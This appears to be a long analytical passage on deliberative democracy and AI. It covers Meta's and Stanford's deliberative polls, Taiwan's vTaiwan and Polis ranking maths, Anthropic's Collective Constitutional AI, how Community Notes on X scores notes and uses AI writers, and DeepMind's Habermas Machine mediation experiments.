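The Stanford polls show the opposite. Meta's largest measured effect was just over one point, in Brazil. In Dallas, Republicans moved by 1.3 points and Democrats by 3.3 on the savings bond alone. But the polls differed in more than novelty. The Dallas event was longer and face to face, and many of the chatbot proposals were so mild that most people already agreed with them, which left less room for change. The savings bond was also a fairly new idea to most voters, even though it came from a partisan campaign, so the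 collapse in its support fits the New Haven pattern better than the contrast between the two Stanford polls suggests.

A quiz gives some direct evidence of learning. Chang and colleagues asked five questions about AI before and after the forum, and the briefing contained all the answers. The share who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is rose from 40% to 60% in Germany and from 34% to 50% in the United States. In Brazil, the share of correct answers rose 7 points on that question but fell 2 points on how chatbots work. After the forum, fewer than half answered correctly in 16 of the 20 combinations of country and question. Some questions were harder because they had several correct options, but participants clearly hadn't absorbed the whole briefing. Their answers to the proposals must partly reflect what they heard from one another or what they already thought.

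Their answers also depended on wording. After deliberating, 38% of Brazilians agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", but 64% agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. The second proposal is more permissive in most respects, and at least a quarter of the participants supported only that one. The words "within legal bounds" may have reassured some of them. More likely, many reacted to the mention of romance, which suggests that a weekend of discussion had not led them to a settled principle about what adults may do with a chatbot. In the United States, the gap in support between the two proposals was only 5 points.

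There is little sign that the briefing pushed participants towards views that would suit Meta. They became more opposed to the secret use of personal data, which a company might well have preferred to keep as an option. The briefing could still have been slanted in a subtler way, through what it treated as open to debate. To detect that, organisers would need to have two teams with different outlooks write separate briefings, then randomly assign groups to one or the other. If both sets of groups reached similar conclusions, those conclusions would not depend much on who wrote the briefing. Neither Stanford poll tested this, because all participants in each received the same materials.

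### Who set the agenda, and what followed

An advisory committee checked the 2023 briefing for Meta's forum, and participants chose the questions they put to experts. But Meta chose the countries, and the proposals dealt with how chatbots should behave after release, so participants did not vote on whether or how fast Meta should release them. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, by contrast, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's.

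The industry-wide forum of 2025 had a similar limit. Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part alongside Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab described the forum as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents", and the lab's earlier announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, promised feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". One of the two guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents. A company would ask the same question in market research, and asking it takes for granted that agents are coming.

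The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that advised the organisers, acknowledges in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are already deploying agents and that "decisions are de facto being made". It also ran its own international survey on how far people would trust agents. CIP's *Democracy and AI* describes another American process, on what it would mean for AI to be politically unbiased. CIP argues that experts cannot settle this because no definition they offered would satisfy all sides in a polarised country. That question is both charged and new, so it is a better test of deliberation than the question of how often a chatbot should mention that it is a machine.

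Meta's response to its forums has mostly concerned the process. Its governance director published the first results on AI and announced another forum in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). After the 2024 event, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, and the Stanford lab arranged calls to tell past participants what had come of their input. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real" but added that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system. None of these statements names a product decision that Meta reversed because participants objected. Advice to tell users more and give them more control is easy to adopt because it leaves the product largely intact, so advice that would cost Meta a lot of money would better test its commitment.

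Taiwan's government used the method on fraudulent online advertising, which people were already angry about. Scammers were taking people's savings through advertisements, some with AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs invited randomly chosen residents by text message, and several hundred of them discussed remedies in small online groups on the Stanford platform. They supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and share liability for victims' losses. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both kinds of provisions.

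Taiwan moved impressively fast compared with France, which spent three years on assisted dying, but the two cases are very different. Almost nobody defends fraudulent advertisements, and the ministry was already looking for ways to regulate the platforms. The participants may have added detail and public backing to a law that Taiwan would have passed anyway. Still, the ministry consulted them before the law was written, and it asked them about obligations that large technology companies had reason to resist.

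## Online platforms that look for agreement across camps: vTaiwan and Community Notes

Taiwan had been asking the public for advice online for almost a decade before its 2024 deliberation on fraudulent advertisements. In 2014 students occupied the parliament for three weeks to protest a trade agreement with China. A government minister later invited g0v ("gov zero"), a network of volunteer programmers, to create a better way to consult people on new laws. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combines online surveys with broadcast meetings, and in 2015 they began using Polis for the surveys.

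Polis and Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, both use bridging, which rewards support from opposing camps. They can handle thousands of participants cheaply, but on the most divisive questions they may find no points that both sides accept, or only minor ones.

### How Polis ranks statements

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with statements of up to 140 characters. Participants vote on them one at a time and can add their own, which the organiser may screen. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 conversations. A typical one had 332 participants and 128 statements and lasted 11 days. The organiser had usually written about 23 of the statements, and participants voted on about 32 each.

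To form the groups, the software finds the two dimensions along which people's votes differ most. It places everyone on a map using these dimensions, then puts people who are close together into two to five groups, without requiring anyone to state their party or age.

For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(1 + agreeing votes) ÷ (2 + votes cast)

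The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until the group has cast enough votes to move it. The software multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score.

Suppose 200 people form a group of 150 and a group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 150 | Agree in group of 50 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement Y | 147 | 10 | 78.5% | (148 ÷ 152) × (11 ÷ 52) = 0.21 |
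| Statement X | 105 | 35 | 70% | (106 ÷ 152) × (36 ÷ 52) = 0.48 |

Polis ranks X first, although Y would win an ordinary vote. The designers wanted even one small group united against a statement to be able to keep its score low, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, published by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis.

The ranking depends on how the software draws the groups. If it split the same people into two groups of 100, each with 75 people from the larger camp and 25 from the smaller, Y would score about 0.61 and X would still score 0.48. Real groupings are somewhat arbitrary too. Three quarters of the conversations in Gelauff's data ended with two groups, the smallest number the software looks for. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the published one in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't claim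 that the new groupings are better, but a finding that a public "falls into two camps" may partly reflect how the software groups people.

Polis also tends to show people statements that others have already agreed with. All else being equal, a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements is 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten disagreements and no agreements. About 82% of statements attracted more agreement than disagreement, but it is unclear how much of that is due to this weighting. Gelauff suggests investigating this with conversations from between March 2025 and July 2026, when a software error gave every statement the same chance of appearing.

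A high score is therefore good evidence that a statement is acceptable to the groups the software found, but weaker evidence of what participants most wanted to say. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt that a summary from another voting method represented them better than the one from Polis.

### Uber in Taiwan, 2015

Uber's cheapest service, UberX, let people without taxi licences carry paying passengers in their own cars, which Taiwanese law was not written to handle. The question was new and moderately heated, since taxi drivers were angry but most other people had no long-standing loyalty to either side.

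Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that about 3,000 people took part in the four-week Polis survey in the summer of 2015. Audrey Tang, who helped run the consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said they included UberX drivers, taxi drivers and people who drove for neither. The points of agreement set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August, which the organisers broadcast live. Under vTaiwan's procedure, the government agreed to act on such points or explain, point by point, why it could not.

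The software sorted participants into two groups, roughly for and against Uber. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the consultation's daily data, warns that the algorithm's influence is hard to separate from that of the website's design, the users' behaviour and the issue itself.

One of the most popular statements was that the government should use the occasion to make taxi companies improve their management, so that drivers and passengers would get the same quality of service as with Uber. It won 95% support across the groups, according to notes by nishio that draw on an article by Paula Berman. People disagreed much more about safety. In its own analysis of the results, Uber reported that 81% of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34% of those who had not. The company concluded that it needed to correct non-users' misunderstandings. That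 conclusion suits Uber, but the gap could also be explained by people avoiding the service because they thought it unsafe.

In 2016 the government announced rules that let taxis work through apps without being painted yellow, as long as they charged at least the metered fare and showed passengers who the driver was. But Uber kept using unlicensed drivers. Parliament raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million, then about $800,000, and Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017. It returned with licensed rental cars, until another rule in 2019 ended that arrangement and pushed its drivers into the app-based taxi scheme.

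The consultation produced more than platitudes, since Uber ended up working under rules much like those announced in 2016. But participants did not settle the central dispute over whether Uber could run a taxi service outside taxi law. The government did that with fines and regulations over the next four years. It might have done the same without vTaiwan, as governments elsewhere also brought Uber under licensing rules.

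### What became of vTaiwan

The organisers succeeded even faster with a technical question that angered few people. In February 2015, before the Uber survey, they opened a consultation on a new type of closely held company. It drew about 200 suggestions, and the agreed position became law on 1 May.

By a widely quoted count, vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues by 2018, and the government had acted on about four fifths of them. However, officials helped choose the issues and may have brought those they already intended to act on. They did not have to bring any. Officials used vTaiwan much less after 2018, and volunteers have largely kept it going since.

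Agreement did not guarantee a law either. In 2016, participants agreed on how to allow online sales of alcohol while keeping it from minors, but such sales remained illegal for years.

The Computational Democracy Project describes vTaiwan's focus on issues with an online component as strategic. The questions that divided Taiwan most deeply in those years, such as same-sex marriage and nuclear power, went to national referendums in 2018 instead. vTaiwan therefore offers almost no evidence about how Polis performs on a question as charged as abortion was in Ireland.

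*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a later vTaiwan deliberation on AI regulation, in which Polis found five opinion groups. The paper's procedure pairs the Polis survey with a meeting where participants vote on the divisive statements, hear from people in different opinion groups, and then vote again. The discussion therefore focuses on disagreements, which would rank low in a list ordered by agreement.

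### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project applied Polis to an even newer question, how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles the model uses to criticise and revise its answers. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to represent the population, used Polis to produce an alternative. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, and the researchers turned the widely supported statements into principles.

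About half the ideas in the public's version overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each version. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

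Participants agreed on most things but split over whether a chatbot should put the common good or individual liberty first. The researchers left out the statements on both sides, as the bridging rule required, but a chatbot still has to answer questions about gun control and compulsory vaccination. When a constitution omits a divisive principle, the company's other training determines how the model handles it.

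The project has had a small direct effect. In 2024 Anthropic added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for the Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026 without putting its contents to a public vote. The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules from the public, but Anthropic has not made that its normal practice.

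### How Community Notes decides what to show

A survey that lasts several weeks is fast enough for chatbot rules or taxi licences, but a false rumour about a shooting can reach millions of people in an afternoon. X began testing Community Notes in January 2021, under its former owners. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

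The software counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits an equation to them:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's term is high for people who find most notes helpful. Raters do not declare their politics, so the software infers each rater's viewpoint from the pattern of ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that negative viewpoint values closely match left-leaning views and positive values right-leaning ones. The note's term measures the support that remains after accounting for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X normally shows a note to everyone if this term reaches about 0.4.

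Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, every rater's own term is zero, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Everyone on the left rates a note helpful, and everyone on the right rates it not helpful. A note viewpoint of −0.5 then explains all the ratings:

left: 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

right: 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

The note's own term is zero, so X does not show it. The term would still be zero if 90% of the raters leaned left, giving the note 90% support. If the ratings instead averaged 0.95 on the left and 0.85 on the right, the term would be 0.4, just enough for X to show the note.

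The real calculation also pulls each note's term towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, report that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026).

A single viewpoint number captures only one divide, so raters on the left and right can agree while sharing some other bias. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the equation with more viewpoint numbers to identify notes and communities missed by the simple version. It also cites a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

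### Accuracy, reach and delay

Miller and colleagues cite three studies of Community Notes. One found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Outside researchers produced all three findings from X's public data, so the company's interest in the findings is not a strong reason to doubt them.

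But a note can't undo reposts that have already happened. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, a 46% drop in the remainder reduces the total by only about 9%.

Notes often appear long after the post. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed about 1.8 million notes. Those that X published appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers only health, reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. A few notes take days, which pulls the average above the median.

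The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that the average wait was 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so the institute may have measured the time to that deadline instead of how long the note took to first appear.

Most notes never appear. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that only 11.5% reached the agreement needed for publication, and a running count in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives 10.9% of about 2.2 million. These figures overstate how often the system fails, because many notes are duplicates, mistakes or arguments. On 69% of posts with several notes, the writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading. One bot-like account that reports cryptocurrency scams submitted more than 43,000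 notes, of which 3.1% appeared.

A fairer test of Community Notes is how often false posts stay uncorrected when somebody has written an accurate note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH (2024)), a campaign group that X has sued over its criticism, examined misleading posts about that year's US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X showed ordinary users no note on 74% of them. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied that notes on the election had appeared on thousands of posts within a month and had been seen tens of millions of times, according to Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*. Both claims can be true, since thousands of published notes can still be a small share of those needed.

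### War, a killing and a vote count

Early in the war between Israel and Hamas that began in October 2023, two accounts with paid verification badges posted false claims that went viral. Community Notes eventually appeared on both posts. ProPublica, which investigated with Columbia University's Tow Center, reports that the notes had about 900,000 views, less than 15% of the posts' total. A third false post in the investigation still had no note.

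After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in September 2025, more than 46,000 posts on X about the killing contained the word "trans". Most wrongly speculated that the killer was transgender, according to Good Morning America (2025). Researchers have not published a count of how many of these posts carried notes. Note writers had little to cite until the police identified a suspect, so even raters with no political loyalties might have had to wait. Note writers had an easier job with a viral video that supposedly showed Kirk using an anti-Asian slur. A note explained that Kirk had been shouting the name of a commentator, Cenk Uygur, and viewers could check the recording.

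During the count for the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, people on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes contained none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. There was evidence to refute this. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated the candidates' totals in two steps, one minute apart, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Across both steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

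In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, and many of these cited official results, but none of the 60 appeared. The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters did not agree, even though a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration had called the claim false.

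Some of the people who spread the rumour were influencers paid by prediction markets to post about elections. Kalshi eventually asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the result. DiResta observes that the betting companies acted against the falsehood faster than X's own system did.

The pattern continued in the autumn, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the November midterm elections and found notes on only 13 of them. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) gives the share without notes as 93.1%, which implies a sample of about 190. At least four of the posts came from Elon Musk, the owner of X, and none of those had a note. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not hold for all false claims about the elections, but a few unlucky cases cannot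 explain a share this high.

### When AI writes the notes

X tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. The first AI writer began writing notes in September 2025. Developers must pass automatic quality checks before their systems can publish notes for rating, and systems whose notes succeed more often may submit more each day.

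Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day had risen by 86% by September 2026. In June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only from people. AI therefore added coverage, although some of the posts it reached first might otherwise have got a human note later.

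Raters also seem to prefer AI notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined the first seven months and found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human notes. However, AI notes did not get a verdict significantly faster, with a median time of about six hours for both.

Li and Bakker made a closer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI notes appeared, 13% against 18% of the human notes, but the AI usually started later because X gave it a post only after enough users had asked for a note. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

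On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Better writing therefore helps a note least with right-leaning raters, whose agreement it also needs. AI alone wrote thirteen of the unpublished notes on the Los Angeles rumour.

X's system may also avoid hard topics. It writes notes only on posts that a statistical model rates as likely to end up with a published note. In the largest stream of posts, this model discards 83%, including about a quarter of those on which people later got a note published. Another model withdraws notes that early raters dislike, sometimes after only three or four ratings. Both models save volunteers' time. But if partisans regularly reject corrections of a certain kind of falsehood, a system trained on their past ratings would presumably learn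 not to write them.

An AI writer also needs sources it can access. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes how DiResta's bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. In Los Angeles, X's own AI tool first confirmed that the misleading screenshot was genuine without checking whether the claim was true.

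False notes can spread without the raters' approval. An AI account wrote a false note about a video of a "No Kings" protest against Trump, and people used it to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. According to CJR, screenshots of the note circulated before volunteers had finished rating it.

People still decide which notes appear by rating them, but Indicator found that eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes. DiResta reports that X runs the six dominant accounts. X has published the system's code and the rating data, so outsiders can at least check for political bias in what these accounts write about.

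### Agreement on the edges of a dispute

Critics of bridging argue that it works only where people hardly disagree. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: a widely approved statement may be one that everybody takes for granted, far from the core of the debate. Wanting better taxis is a fair example. Notes on the 2024 US election also fit the criticism. Poynter (2024) found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial, rather than reported problems at polling stations.

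Raters approved many accurate notes about vaccines, a highly political subject in the United States, so the criticism goes too far if it means that bridging fails on every charged subject. A note's subject may matter less than whether one political side has a stake in the false claim. DiResta reports good results on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, which no party defends, and poor results on claims of election fraud. The 97% accuracy figure for vaccine notes doesn't refute this, because it covers only published notes and not the accurate ones that raters blocked.

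Requiring agreement makes more sense for questions of value than for questions of fact. If Uber's supporters and opponents cannot agree on a rule, the government learns that imposing one will leave many people aggrieved. But disagreement between Republicans and Democrats over a vote count does not change the count. DiResta worries that Community Notes measures only "whether people who disagree about it can agree on a note". On a prediction market, someone who had read the county's figures could have bet against the believers and moved the price without persuading any of them.

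If Community Notes replaced the requirement for agreement across camps with a simple majority, the side with more raters could attach notes to its opponents' posts, which the requirement was meant to prevent. Contributors already tend to rate notes by the other side as unhelpful. X could lower the threshold for claims that official records can settle, but somebody would have to decide which claims those are, and many users distrust anyone with that power.

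Novelty probably helped vTaiwan in 2015, because most people had not yet taken a side on Uber. It makes Community Notes less effective, because in the first hours after a shooting there may be no reliable source to cite. By the time evidence arrives, people have seen the rumour and may have become attached to it.

Community Notes works better alongside professional fact-checkers than in place of them, partly because volunteers rely on their work. About a third of notes cite a fact-checking source, according to a study mentioned by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues. Meta nevertheless ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and adopted notes based on X's model. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, although its Oversight Board had said notes were not an adequate replacement.

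## AI as mediator: the Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes can only rank statements that somebody has already written, but a language model can write a new one that combines several people's views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such a model could mediate between people who disagree (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They call their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

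The 2023 experiments used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that today's models far surpass, so the results are a poor guide to how well AI can now write group statements. But most doubts about the method concern what people's agreement means, and a better model would not remove those doubts.

### From five opinions to one statement

Participants worked in groups of about five and never met or wrote to one another. A question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 took them about 15 minutes, in these steps:

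1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each member's paragraph how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves.
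5. Members privately criticise the statement that came top.
6. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements. Members rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Suppose a group of five has three drafts, A, B and C. Two members would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one member puts B first, but three prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins. The rule, called the Schulze method, always picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

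In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The small model that predicted rankings was trained on earlier participants' real rankings, and it outperformed a much larger general-purpose model of the time. Developers who just asked a newer chatbot for a compromise would lose that advantage.

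### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Group members chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time.

That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the researchers did not compare the system with professional mediators. Only 439 of the project's 5,734 participants took part in the comparison with amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the statements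 summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

In three sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised after their criticisms to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People may like a revision simply because they put effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the criticisms. Members ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

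Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of group members on each side of the question, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing this in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous discussions rose from 23% to 39%.

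Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, which suggests the group statement mattered. However, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, who hears each person privately.

Most participants were volunteers from an online recruitment site. Only a separate group of 200 was chosen to match the British population, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes all 5,734 participants as representative. The 200 discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour online meetings. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the other participants had, and agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose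 from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

The researchers called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert witnesses and lasted three hours, compared with 27 days for the French convention. It also had no control group, so some of the opinion change might have come simply from spending time thinking about the questions.

### How minority opinions fared

A mediator that seeks wide approval might be expected to write for the majority. To check, the researchers used software that places a text on a line between "disagree" and "agree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the two sides:

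position of statement = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

On questions that divided a group, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its weight in the first statements was 0.29, matching its share, and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale from −1 (the minority's position) to +1 (the majority's), the criticisms moved the typical statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the middle.

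Although dissenters gained influence over the wording, members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Members who switched may have heard better arguments, or may have adjusted to the group, as people did in the Colorado experiment. Tessler and colleagues found that groups shown more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, which is some evidence against simple pressure from the text.

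AI summaries may represent minorities less well when the group is larger. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions at once, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented minority opinions less well than others. A summary of a thousand paragraphs is also hard to check, whereas a dissenter in a group of five can object and see whether the next draft addresses the objection.

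The 2026 follow-up proposes splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could inspect the result at every stage, which would make invented opinions easier to catch. But a view held by one person at each table could be lost, since it would have to get through three rounds of compromise.

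### Newer models and more bitter disputes

The original researchers chose questions unlikely to provoke offensive comments. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a much harder setting. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used GPT-4 models to help more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agree on joint statements.

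They first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Participants wrote answers and voted on one another's. Bridging software picked the answers that had support on all sides, and the language model combined them into clear statements. Reviewers from each side checked these statements, and then everyone voted on the final wording. AI played no part in counting the votes. At least 84% of each group supported every published statement. Participants ranked the demand for "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first.

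This shows that the method can produce a specific demand in the middle of a war, but not that AI can reconcile the two populations, because everyone involved already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study and had no comparison group. Israeli participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 was unacceptable, and some organisers feared that this would rule out discussing its causes. A useful step came when a small group of Israelis and Palestinians talked with each other and agreed that it was acceptable to explain why the attack happened but not to call it morally right.

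Seeking common ground can backfire when a group is one-sided. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compare two uses of DeepSeek-V4 in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One AI summarised the discussion and suggested compromises, and the other introduced arguments from types of people missing from the group. More participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned with the first AI than with the second. This fits Sunstein's explanation of polarisation, since a summary of a one-sided discussion mostly repeats arguments for that side. But the study was a pilot with only 16 students and no groups without AI.

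AI can also work with people one at a time. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on disputed American policies, with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position on a mental-health-based gun law. Those with extreme views became more moderate than people who wrote reflections alone or had help with grammar. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested rewordings during arguments between political opponents. This improved the conversation but didn't change their policy views. Whether AI help changes opinions evidently depends on what the AI does, so organisers who only want a civil discussion need not use a tool that also shifts people's views.

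### Summaries of public consultations

Governments have mostly needed AI to read public submissions, a more modest job than mediation. In early 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents how the city should grow. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, reports that nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the population, submitted 2,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, sorted the material into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. One theme they identified was that residents did not want their city to imitate Nashville.

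Lukensmeyer also writes that the AI found 3,940 unique concepts, nearly twice the number of ideas submitted. Some submissions may have contained several concepts, but a resident who reads only the summary can't tell whether the software split up submissions or invented ideas. Votes on the original statements let anyone check the AI's account.

Jigsaw went further in We the People, a series of online conversations with more than 2,400 Americans from every congressional district. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, participants voted on propositions that AI had written from their conversations. They could reject bad wording this way, but could not vote on ideas the AI had left out.

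*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. An AI mediator could therefore make a deliberative body less representative by discouraging these people from joining, and weighting by age or region would not correct that.

### What agreement on a text is worth

People can endorse a statement without being ready to act on it. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders also agreed on an international fund to prepare a long-term solution, which leaves open who would pay and who would control the money. The French convention likewise backed active help to die, though no single version of it had a majority. A skilled writer can often word a statement generally enough to avoid such differences.

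Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where the group stands. A government could use such a statement to set the agenda for later negotiation. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it makes the 56% weaker evidence of common ground, since some people who endorsed the same statement may still have disagreed on policy.

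The participants' reports raise a similar doubt. In 60% of cases they said their view had not changed, yet in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. In at least a quarter of all cases, then, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the group's wording. The AI may have put their view more clearly, or they may have liked a balanced paragraph without looking closely at what it committed them to.

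Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the study cannot distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who accepted a pleasing text. The paper proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index instead. Researchers ask participants which considerations matter to them and which policies they prefer, then check whether pairs who agree on the considerations also agree on the policies. Participants can score well while disagreeing, as long as their disagreement over policy matches their disagreement over considerations. To apply the index to the Habermas Machine, researchers would only need to add a questionnaire before and after the same kind of experiment.

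Flechtner applied the index to groups made up entirely of AI agents, using models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across 1,980 runs, the agents' discussions were about as polite and well argued as human ones, but their index rose by only about 30% as much as it did in human assemblies. The agents also started with about a third as much diversity of opinion as the human assemblies. These results count against replacing citizens with AI, but they are much less relevant to an AI that mediates between citizens, who bring their own disagreements.

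*Habermolt* (2026) nevertheless describes a system in which AI representatives replace people who lack the time to deliberate. Shao (2026) gives a reason for caution in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had worked in groups on a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups did, and the extra agreement did not make them more accurate.

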